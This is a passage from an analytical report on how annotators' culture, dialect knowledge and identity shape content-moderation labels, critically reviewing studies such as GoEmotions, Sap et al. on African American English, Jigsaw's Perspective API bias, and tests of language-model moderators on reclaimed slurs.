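To find out why Americans and Indians disagreed, Bui and colleagues showed the disputed memes to seven bilingual people with ties to both countries. About 54% of the reasons they gave concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors made up about 5%. These explanations have the same weakness as the one for Clarifai's labels, since they come from people who did not do the labelling.

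Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge rather than norms. One meme joked about arriving "just in time" for New Year in Cologne, and only the German annotators labelled it hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, the city recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute about refugee policy. Someone who has never heard of that night would see a harmless joke about travel.

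The largest differences appear in *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025), but they are the hardest to interpret. Three unpaid volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. In the original dataset, which Ajayi and colleagues describe as the work of Western annotators, 46% of the exchanges were labelled unsafe. The share rose to 88% in the new labels, which matched the old ones on only 55% of the exchanges.

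Much of this gap may have nothing to do with culture. The new label was "unsafe" if at least three of the six volunteers said so, so a tie counted as unsafe. About half the exchanges were in two categories where the original labels came from classifiers and people checked only a sample, so the volunteers there were disagreeing with a program. The gap was also wide for biased opinions, a category without this problem, where the share of exchanges labelled unsafe rose from 44% to 99%. Some of the volunteers' reasons in that category suggest that they read the task more strictly and considered it unsafe for a chatbot not to object to a prejudiced remark.

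The Nigerian and Indian majority labels resembled each other more than either resembled the original labels. The correlation was 0.50 between the two countries, 0.33 between Nigeria and the original, and 0.22 between India and the original. All six volunteers worked under the same new instructions, so the similarity could come from the instructions as much as from culture.

### Predicting one person's label

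In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. They took models that predict how each annotator will label toxic content and added components for the annotators' sociodemographic groups. This did not significantly improve the predictions. They concluded that people's labels depend on much more than sociodemographics.

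Their result is a good reason not to treat an annotator as a typical member of a group. A survey of Indian opinion can't show what any particular person on the Clarifai project thought of same-sex couples. But pools may still differ, and a client's choice of pool may still change the labels.

Suppose 60% of one pool of annotators and 40% of another would call a certain kind of comment offensive. Guessing one person's label from their pool alone would be right 60% of the time, not much better than chance. But if eleven people from a pool vote on each comment, the majority will label 75.3% of these comments offensive in the first pool and 24.7% in the second, so the choice of pool greatly affects the merged labels. The models also learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels, so they may already have picked up much of the information that group membership could have added.

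Newer work supports part of the objection. *Who and What?* (2026) compared how much annotators' characteristics and the text influenced ratings of offensiveness in one dataset. No annotator characteristic had a robust effect by itself, and five of the seven robust effects came from features of the text, such as hateful words or the names of national, religious and political groups. But the older the annotators were, the more hateful words influenced their ratings. Testing only for an overall difference between older and younger annotators would miss this, just as averaging over all comments can miss a disagreement about same-sex couples.

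### Survey participants and trained contractors

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions at an annotation firm. Davani and colleagues deliberately chose survey participants over annotators from dedicated platforms, noting that such annotators often have special training and that most of these platforms offer little cultural variety. Their participants typically spent 13 minutes on the task, and half of them had no definition. A contractor's employees may work on one project for months, with detailed guidelines and a team lead who answers questions.

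Those conditions could make national differences smaller or larger. Clear guidelines leave less room for personal standards, so teams in Cairo and Auckland might label the same comments alike. But colleagues in an office can adopt one another's mistakes, which people in a survey can't do, so a contractor's team could produce labels more uniform than any in the 21-country data.

The volunteers for *DIASAFETY-CC* were the closest to contractors in how they were trained and worked. They received written guidelines, an individual training session and feedback on a trial round, then labelled about 100 exchanges a day. The three Indian volunteers agreed moderately well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.42, but the three Nigerians scored 0.19. The same preparation did not make both teams equally consistent, though one unusual volunteer in a team of three could be enough to cause the difference.

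## Text labelled by people who do not know the local language use

The German annotators who labelled the joke about New Year in Cologne as hate speech may have been no stricter than the others, because they knew what it referred to. A wrong label that comes from missing knowledge is an error of understanding. A rough way to tell it from a difference of norms is to ask whether an explanation would change the annotator's mind. An annotator could learn about the Cologne reference in a few minutes, but a glossary would not have persuaded one who considers same-sex couples indecent.

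Errors of understanding can still be shared errors, because a whole annotator pool may not know the same slang word.

### Reddit slang labelled in India

In 2020 Google researchers released GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 English comments from Reddit, an American discussion site (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020). Its 82 annotators marked which of 27 emotions, such as anger or love, the writer of each comment expressed. Emotion labels differ from moderation labels, but the researchers mention detecting harmful online behaviour as one use for such work, and a moderation classifier also has to tell friendly swearing from angry swearing.

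All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. Three of them labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if the first three chose no emotion in common. They could not see who wrote the comment or which forum it came from.

At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments. Agreement looks much worse on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and averages about 0.29 across the 27 emotions. Gratitude scored 0.75, anger 0.31, annoyance 0.19 and grief 0.10. Annotators agreed most on emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude. But annotators who all mistook a cheerful swear word for anger would agree perfectly, so agreement doesn't measure whether they understood the slang.

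Demszky and colleagues list the annotators' background among the dataset's potential biases and warn that these probably affect both the labels and any model trained on them. In a footnote, they cite evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. The study was of tone of voice, so it is weak evidence that the two groups would interpret Reddit slang the same way.

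### Surge AI's recheck

In July 2022 The Next Web (2022) reported that Surge AI, a company that sells labels made by its own workers, had rechecked part of the dataset. Surge took 1,000 random comments and asked its workers whether each comment's original emotion label was reasonably accurate. The workers found strong errors in 308.

Many of the published examples involve slang or jokes. Google's annotators labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger. They also chose anger for a comment that combined "bae", a term of affection, with a mock-indignant "how dare you". They labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love.

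Surge blames annotators who don't know American English and culture. This is a guess based on the labels, like the explanation for Clarifai's labels, and Surge goes too far when it calls the annotators "non-fluent". The original paper contains some indirect evidence for Surge's explanation. Two of the five words most strongly associated with the label "anger" are swear words, and a third is "dare". But angry people swear, so correct labels could produce the same list.

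The instructions probably made the problem worse. Annotators who weren't certain that a comment expressed any emotion had to choose "neutral". Someone who had never heard of Kamala Harris could therefore follow the rules and still label "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" as neutral, as Google's annotators did. Annotators could tick a box for difficult comments, but they did so for only 1.6% of comments, and they would have had no reason to tick it for slang they wrongly believed they understood.

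Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, divide annotation bias into bias from the instructions, the annotators and the cultural context, and note that a biased label often involves all three. The Harris comment is a good example. An American would probably have recognised the name, but a rule sending unfamiliar comments to a second team would also have helped.

### How much of the 30% is about American English

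Surge found 308 errors in a random sample of 1,000 comments, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 34% for the error rate. This sampling uncertainty matters less than the uncertainty about who judged the labels. Surge competes for this kind of work and used the result to advertise its own annotators, whom it describes as native speakers of American English and heavy Reddit users. It doesn't report how many people judged each comment or how often they agreed.

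Surge also reports no comparison with labels from Americans who worked under the same conditions, and they would have made mistakes too. One of Surge's examples is a comment about "traps" that hide the sun, which came from a bodybuilding forum and referred to the trapezius muscles. Surge concedes that a reader without this context probably wouldn't understand it. Avoiding other mistakes takes no knowledge of America. Google's annotators labelled "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval, and Surge says it can't explain why. A misclick or carelessness seems more likely than poor English.

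Before training their model, Demszky and colleagues removed every emotion that only one annotator had chosen for a comment. Surge doesn't say whether its sample included the removed labels. If it did, some of the 308 errors were never used to train Google's model.

The 30% is therefore a competitor's estimate of how many labels are bad for any reason, and the share caused by unfamiliar language must be smaller. *Agree not to Disagree*, a blog post about the same dataset, found that all the annotators of a comment chose exactly the same emotions in only 13.6% of cases. This figure measures agreement rather than error, and one differing annotator is enough to exclude a comment from it. Nobody seems to have done a fair recheck of GoEmotions, which would give the same comments to Indian and American annotators and have people judge the labels without knowing which group chose them.

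### American sarcasm and two Indian linguists

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) had already run a smaller version of that comparison for sarcasm. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, two Indian linguists labelled 2,278 tweets and 5,854 discussion forum posts that American annotators had previously labelled as sarcastic or not. Both linguists were over 50 and had more than 8,000 hours of experience labelling English documents, so a lack of English or training is not a plausible explanation for their difficulties.

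What they lacked was knowledge of particular people and situations. They had to look up Terri Schiavo, the American at the centre of a famous right-to-die case. They missed the sarcasm in "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" because they did not think of the long commute. A tweet that cheered about working while the sun was out puzzled them because they weren't sure that sunshine was pleasant, given the temperatures in India. (Not all of the missing knowledge was American. One tweet they struggled with was about West Ham, a London football club.)

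On the tweets, the original American annotators had agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81. The two linguists agreed with each other at 0.69 and with the American labels at 0.52 and 0.51. On the forum posts, the linguists agreed with each other at 0.70, but one agreed with the American labels at 0.57 and the other at only 0.29, even though the two shared a nationality, profession and age group.

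They also made mistakes in both directions. On tweets, they were suspicious of every sentence and marked as sarcastic about a fifth of those the Americans considered sincere. On forum posts, they missed more sarcasm, and the second linguist recognised only 41% of the posts the Americans had labelled sarcastic. A moderation team with the same trouble may over-flag one kind of text and overlook violations in another.

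Joshi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each set of labels and tested it against the American labels. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random sarcastic text higher than a random sincere one.

| Material | Training labels | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | American | 80.5% | 0.816 |
| Tweets | Indian | 74.1% | 0.771 |
| Forum posts | American | 83.9% | 0.734 |
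| Forum posts | Indian | 79.4% | 0.669 |

Neither drop was statistically significant, but every measure fell on both kinds of text, and p-values of 0.22 and 0.48 are compatible with a fairly large effect as well as with none. This evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the annotators' difficulties did not seriously harm the classifier. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because most of the texts were sincere. A program that labelled every text "not sarcastic" would be right on 77.8% of the tweets, more than the classifier trained on Indian labels, and on 87.3% of the forum posts, more than either classifier.

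However, the test favoured the American labels because the classifier trained on them was also tested on labels from the same source. It could therefore benefit from the Americans' labelling habits as well as their knowledge. Training on labels from a second group of Americans might also have lowered performance, though probably by less.

The researchers also found a simple way to reduce such errors. The linguists looked up slang in Urban Dictionary, a user-written online dictionary, and often understood a word after seeing it a few times. They then had to check their earlier labels, so the researchers recommend software that lets annotators correct previous answers. An annotator with a high daily quota may not have time to make these corrections.

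### Native speakers of the wrong Arabic

American annotators can also misread American sarcasm. *iSarcasm* (2019) argues that labels should reflect the writer's own intention, because outside annotators may miss it. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) used labels of this kind for 1,400 Arabic sentences, whose writers had stated which dialect they were using and whether they were being sarcastic. The researchers collected five new labels per sentence from 22 native Arabic speakers through Appen, a crowdsourcing platform.

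Arabic makes a good test because its native speakers learn the same standard Arabic for news and books, but in everyday life speak dialects that can be incomprehensible to one another. Eleven of the 22 annotators had grown up with Egyptian Arabic, six with Levantine, four with Maghrebi (the Arabic of north-west Africa) and one with Gulf Arabic. Only 43 of the 270 labels for Maghrebi sentences came from Maghrebi speakers. A client that asked a contractor only for native Arabic speakers could easily end up with a similar mismatch.

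The annotators often didn't notice that a sentence was outside their own dialect. Egyptian speakers gave 108 labels to Maghrebi sentences, recognising the dialect 3 times and taking the sentence for Egyptian 60 times. Written dialect is hard to place even for locals, and Maghrebi speakers identified their own in only 18 of 43 cases. A system that relies on annotators to pass on text outside their dialect would not work well if they so often mistake it for their own.

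The effect on the sarcasm labels is less clear. Abu Farha and Magdy scored annotators by F1, which combines the share of sarcastic sentences an annotator finds with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that are correct. Annotators generally scored highest on Egyptian or their own dialect, and higher when they had identified the dialect correctly. There were exceptions, such as Maghrebi speakers, who did better on Levantine sentences if they had said they were unfamiliar with Levantine. The researchers suspect that some annotators guessed or underestimated what they knew.

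Sarcasm was also more common in some dialects than in others, which distorts comparisons between them. A quarter of the Egyptian sentences were sarcastic, but only 10 of the 176 Gulf sentences were. An annotator who understood both dialects equally well, found 60% of the sarcastic sentences and wrongly marked 10% of the others as sarcastic would have an F1 score of 0.63 on the Egyptian sentences and 0.37 on the Gulf ones. The low scores that Egyptian and Maghrebi speakers got on Gulf sarcasm may therefore have little to do with dialect. Comparing different speakers on the same dialect avoids this problem, but there was only one Gulf speaker and only 54 Maghrebi sentences.

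Abu Farha and Magdy recommend that clients recruit native speakers of the relevant dialect. This seems right, though their study supports it more strongly for recognising dialects than for labelling sarcasm.

### Hate speech that takes local knowledge to recognise

Two projects have tried this remedy on hate speech. In AI4Dignity, which ran in 2021 and 2022, 13 fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected 20,297 hostile passages from social media and messaging groups and labelled them. *Ethical scaling for content moderation*, by Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, describes the work and compares the labels with Perspective API scores.

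Some of the Indian passages contain no word that would alarm an outsider. "I support #GoliMaaro! You?" got a toxicity score of 0.06. The hashtag means "shoot them" and comes from a slogan aimed at Muslims. Another passage, which scored 0.09, began "We are 80%, you are 18%", apparently meaning Hindus and Muslims, and went on to hint at what would happen if the majority hit back. Labelling these passages takes local knowledge that an Indian annotator would have and the American Reddit users who know what "bae" means would lack.

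Perspective also gave Kenyan English low scores. The fact-checkers labelled passages "exclusionary" if they called for or implied the exclusion of a vulnerable group. Perspective's average "identity attack" score for these passages was 0.21 for English from Kenya, 0.51 for English from India and 0.80 for German. The comparison leaves out nearly half of the Kenyan passages (2,485 of 5,180) because they were in Swahili, which Perspective did not support, or in a mixture of Swahili and English.

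These scores are not error rates, partly because the fact-checkers collected only passages they considered extreme. The test can therefore reveal hate speech that Perspective misses but not harmless posts that it flags. The Kenyan passages may also have been milder or less direct than the German ones. Perspective scores toxicity, which is different from danger. English passages that the fact-checkers labelled merely derogatory had a higher average toxicity score (0.48) than those they labelled dangerous (0.39), perhaps because a call to violence can be politely worded.

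Local knowledge improved the list of groups that annotators could name as targets. The researchers' first version included "ethnic minorities", but the Kenyan fact-checkers pointed out that much of the hostility in their country is between the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, both large groups. The researchers added "large ethnic groups", which became the most common target in the Kenyan data, at 45%. The Brazilians asked for "women", who were the target in 42% of the Brazilian data. Without these additions, annotators who fully understood the text would still have had no suitable label for these targets.

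### What local annotators still disagreed about

The fact-checkers understood the passages but often labelled them differently. A second fact-checker from the same country relabelled half of the material, and agreement averaged 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Udupa and colleagues note that other hate speech datasets have similar scores. But most of those datasets also include neutral texts, which are usually easier to label.

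Everyone accepted that all the passages were extreme, but they disagreed about how severe a passage was and whom it targeted. This disagreement can affect moderation because the project's guidelines recommend immediate removal for dangerous speech, while derogatory speech may stay online with less reach. Two locals who agree that a post is hateful could therefore choose labels that lead to very different moderation decisions.

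Attacks on politicians were particularly difficult to label. The guidelines listed politicians as targets only under derogatory speech, the mildest category. A Kenyan fact-checker objected that an attack on a politician is also an attack on the politician's followers and ethnic group, and gave the insult "Sugoi thief" as an example. (Sugoi is the home village of William Ruto, now Kenya's president.) Indian colleagues raised the same problem with Muslim politicians and with Dalits, members of castes that others have long treated as untouchable. As the client, the researchers had to settle this, and they added an instruction to label such passages exclusionary and name the group.

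The second project took place in India under the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings together governments and experts. Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*. Indian annotators looked at tweets and memes about elections and chose whether a platform should remove each one, show it to fewer people ("downrank"), leave it alone or show it to more people ("uprank").

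| | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 333 | 355 |
| Annotators | 17 | 20 |
| Most annotators called the item unclassifiable | 15 | 9 |
| All annotators chose the same action | 39 | 27 |
| Choices ranged from "remove" to "uprank" | 109 | 207 |

These numbers make the disagreement look greater than it was. Each tweet got between 11 and 17 labels, and unanimity is rare in a group that large. If every annotator independently chose the most popular action 90% of the time, 11 annotators would all agree on about 31% of the tweets and 17 on about 17%. In fact, they all agreed on 12%. A single unusual annotator can also put an item in the bottom row, and the report gives no agreement score that corrects for chance. The disagreement is still striking, because for more than half of the memes at least one person wanted to remove the meme while another wanted to promote it.

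Much of this disagreement is probably political rather than linguistic. The annotators were judging election material, and Chakraborti and colleagues expected them to disagree as voters do. The researchers propose training classifiers on the full range of answers and moderating more leniently where opinion is divided. That would work poorly where annotators disagree because some of them misunderstood the text. If only three of twenty annotators recognise a coded threat, the other seventeen have missed it rather than formed a different opinion of it, and a lenient policy would leave the threat online.

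It is also doubtful how local the annotators were. Ten of the 17 came from West Bengal, where most people speak Bengali, but the tweets were mainly in English and Hindi. Fourteen of the 17 were Hindus and two were Muslims. *Nek Minit* (2025), a study of sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, recruited native speakers of each variety as annotators, but acknowledges that usage varies within a country, for instance by state and native language.

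## Dialect and identity words labelled by American crowd workers

Like the annotators in India who misread Reddit slang and American sarcasm, American annotators can misread how other Americans talk. The best-studied example is African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, many of whom also use it on social media.

### Tweets in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Crowd workers on the platform Figure Eight had sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 others into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English.

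Tweets that more closely resembled the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.36). The correlations with "hate speech" (−0.06) and "hateful" (0.14) were much weaker, so the annotators seem to have associated the dialect with rudeness more than with hatred.

These correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong. The first collection came from a Twitter search for words on a list of hate speech terms, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". If tweets in the dialect got into the collection mainly because they contained a listed word, the correlation could appear even with perfect annotators. Figure Eight also had workers in many countries, so the correlations can't show how Americans in particular would label the tweets.

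Classifiers trained on the labels flagged African American English more often than white-aligned English, the paper's term for wording typical of white Americans. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For "abusive" in the second collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The true gaps may be wider, because the test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the annotators' label, even when they had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive.

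A client who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, because the first classifier matched the annotators' labels more often on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on those in white-aligned English (87.5%).

The pattern continued in a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where the first classifier gave tweets in the dialect an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was smaller (20.0% against 13.5%) between tweets by Black and white users who had stated their race in a survey, perhaps because many African Americans don't always tweet in dialect. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally offensive in each group, which Sap and colleagues did not test.

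### Telling annotators the likely dialect

An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the labels themselves depend on what annotators know. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 1,351 tweets, some in African American English and some not, and each tweet got five labels in each of three conditions. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the tweets in African American English.

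| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

On average, both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings on the first question, but only race did so on the second. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the way the researchers collected them can't explain the difference.

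However, a drop in "offensive" labels does not necessarily mean the labels improved. The sample deliberately included tweets from every toxicity category, and nobody asked speakers of the dialect which were harmless. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. To use this method, a client would need a reliable way to detect the dialect and would have to check that annotators didn't start excusing real abuse.

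### Which annotators object to what

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied how annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including those on a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

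Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist and the posts in African American English as more racist. The first link was much stronger, though the paper's abstract presents the two side by side. The correlation was −0.57 for the anti-Black posts and 0.09 for the posts in African American English, so racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in the first set of ratings and less than 1% in the second. Racist beliefs had no significant link with how offensive participants found the posts in African American English.

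In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which were vulgar. The link between racist beliefs and rating African American English as offensive fell just short of statistical significance. But conservatives rated posts in the dialect as significantly more offensive and more racist than liberals did. There is therefore strong evidence that annotators with racist beliefs overlook racism, but weaker evidence that these beliefs cause them to over-flag African American English.

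Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect in either experiment. This suggests that hiring Black annotators would not be enough to prevent over-flagging. The second experiment is the stronger evidence because it included 270 posts in the dialect, some of them vulgar, though only about a fifth of its annotators were Black. The first included only five posts in the dialect, and they were so mild that hardly anyone had a reason to object (one was about spending imaginary money on a home studio).

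### The word "gay" in Jigsaw's training data

Jigsaw's Perspective API also had trouble with the dialect. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday", although speakers of the dialect use the first sentence as a neutral equivalent of the second. Perspective, launched in 2017, was widely used. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its users included The New York Times and Vox Media.

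Jigsaw's own researchers had already found a related problem in a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early versions of the classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Slides about Jigsaw's work from the conference organiser Data Council give a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", just above the 0.8 cut-off at which the Coral Project's comment add-on rejects comments by default.

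The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones, of which 288 would contain "gay". The word would appear in 500 comments overall, so about 58% of the comments containing it would be toxic. The same calculation gives very different results for other words, though the published percentages are heavily rounded.

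| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier could learn from these numbers to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity even if every label was correct, just as Clarifai's earlier filter could learn to use skin colour from correctly labelled photographs.

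### One pair of sentences

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity word and filled the gap with about 50 words. One template was "[identity] people are just like everyone else". Filling it with "gay" and "straight" produces a matched pair of harmless sentences that differ in one word, and a fair classifier should score them about the same. If a classifier gave the first sentence 0.7 and the second 0.1 (invented scores), the difference could only come from that word.

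The full set had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]". The toxic half matters because a classifier that gave every sentence a low score would also treat "gay" and "straight" alike. But a template test can't show why a classifier treats two words differently. The annotators may have marked harmless comments about gay people as toxic, or "gay" may have been common in abusive comments.

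Dixon and colleagues tested the second explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, without changing any existing labels. They chose the passages so that the affected words appeared in more harmless text. Differences in the false-alarm rate between identity words shrank by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages made them slightly larger. The differences were therefore at least partly caused by how often the words appeared in abusive comments. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed (an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960), so a general test would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

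Annotators may not be to blame for the other 71%. Encyclopaedia articles don't read like comments, so the added passages could correct only part of the imbalance. When the researchers had 1,000 of the added texts labelled, annotators marked 99.5% as non-toxic, which suggests that they didn't object to identity words as such. They may still have been harsher on the same words in a heated discussion. Measuring that would require relabelling the original comments.

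Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were for later versions of Perspective, where the comments came from or how the labelling was done. Outsiders can measure how strongly Perspective over-flags a dialect, but without that documentation they can't tell whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text.

### Three American pools label the same comments

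Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, measured the effect of annotators' identity more directly. The researchers, from Google and Jigsaw, recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third were on topics unrelated to either group.

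The average differences were small. The odds that the control pool would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. Both specialised pools labelled slightly more comments as identity attacks than the control pool, but the African American pool labelled slightly fewer as insults.

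Small average differences between pools can hide large disagreements about particular comments, as the 21-country data also suggested. For about one comment in eight, the control pool's average toxicity score differed from a specialised pool's by at least a full step on the four-step scale. The disagreements went in both directions. Four of the five control annotators called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while nobody in the LGBTQ pool did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, and everyone in the LGBTQ pool rated it toxic, while nobody in the control pool did.

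These examples come from the 100 comments with the greatest disagreement, and some gaps that large would arise by chance in a collection of this size. Two groups of five raters from the same pool would differ by a full step on some comments, and Goyal and colleagues don't report how often that would happen. They stress that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity group. But the sample was designed so that two-thirds of all its comments did, so 71% is only slightly more than expected.

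The recruitment process may also have reduced the differences. Candidates had to get at least 75% of the screening questions right, and they saw an explanation whenever they made a mistake. All three pools had therefore learned a similar idea of toxicity before they started labelling.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels. The table shows each classifier's AUC (higher is better) on three tests, with Perspective's for comparison. HateCheck is a set of short test cases for hate speech classifiers.

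| Classifier | Template sentences | HateCheck | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ labels beat the control classifier on the two tests that focus on identity groups. It did worse on the news comments, but ordinary crowd workers labelled that test, so it may have scored lower partly because it had learned a different standard. The control classifier scored one comment, whose writer objected "to the notion that gay marriage is a sin", at 0.520, and the LGBTQ classifier scored it at 0.115.

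Labels that reduce bias against one group may not reduce it against another. The classifier trained on labels from the African American pool was less biased against the word "muslim" than the one trained on the control labels, but more biased against "gay" and "queer". Each pool had only one classifier, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

### Labels for sexist tweets

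In a 2023 study by Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, workers' identity was a poor guide to how accurately they labelled sexism. The study had 109 American workers judge whether tweets aimed at seven public figures were hate speech. The researchers, who included a specialist in discrimination law, had labelled the 140 tweets themselves and counted a worker's label as accurate if it matched theirs. Men and women were about equally accurate.

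Political leaning mattered more. Left-leaning workers matched the researchers on 70.3% of the tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%. The researchers considered 90 of the 140 tweets acceptable, so someone who never chose "hate speech" would have matched them on about 64%, more than the average right-leaning or centrist worker.

Right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers, so they were not more lenient towards sexism. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are delicate and need men's protection, also labelled more tweets as hate speech and were less accurate. They may have taken offence on women's behalf, or some people may have agreed with whatever they read, both in the questionnaire and in the labelling task.

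The labels also depended on what workers thought the client wanted. In separate interviews with nine workers, several said they followed the instructions even when they disagreed, because a client could refuse to pay for work it didn't like.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group now use for themselves, as many do with "queer". The same sentence can be friendly from a group member and hostile from an outsider, so an annotator who sees only the text may be unable to choose the right label.

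Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much a post's perceived harm depends on who wrote it. They turned 109 tweets by non-binary users into templates and inserted different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged each post twice, once assuming the writer belonged to the targeted group and once assuming the writer was an outsider. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful when written by a group member and 82.4% when written by an outsider.

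The researchers also tested Perspective, Detoxify (an open-source classifier), and three language models from 2023 or earlier. On 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, the annotators judged at least 80% of the posts that each system flagged to be harmless. For Perspective, the figure was 92%.

These percentages look so bad partly because hardly any of the posts were harmful. The published detection rates suggest that only about 15 of the 464 were. If so, Perspective flagged around 80 harmless posts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 flagged more than 200. The researchers also made the test hard on purpose by picking tweets that Detoxify rated as highly toxic.

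Telling the language models that the author belonged to the group helped little on its own. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the F1 score on group members' posts from about 0.3 to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA 2. The result resembles that of the experiment in which annotators learned a tweet's likely dialect. Either approach would require a moderation system to know something about the author that the text often doesn't reveal.

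### Perspective's closure and newer classifiers

The results so far concern older systems, and Perspective API is about to close. Its closing notice offers no help in moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study it, and have asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines.

Perspective's mistakes may persist in other systems after it is gone. Developers have used it to remove "toxic" text from language models' training data, and a filter that over-flags African American English removes too much of that dialect. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on labelled comments released by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

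Newer commercial services have similar weaknesses. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five and found that they relied heavily on identity words. The services tended to over-flag dialects, reclaimed words and replies that argued against hate speech, and they missed coded hate speech that named no group.

The most recent test covers systems that replace Perspective with a language model and a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with these labellers, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The moderation systems had no clear advantage over the general models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the prompt changed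 the models' explanations more than their decisions.

Most of these models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. The annotators also had an advantage because the question told them to assume the author belonged to the group. A model that wasn't given this assumption could disagree with them without misinterpreting the post.

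## What annotation firms are told to do

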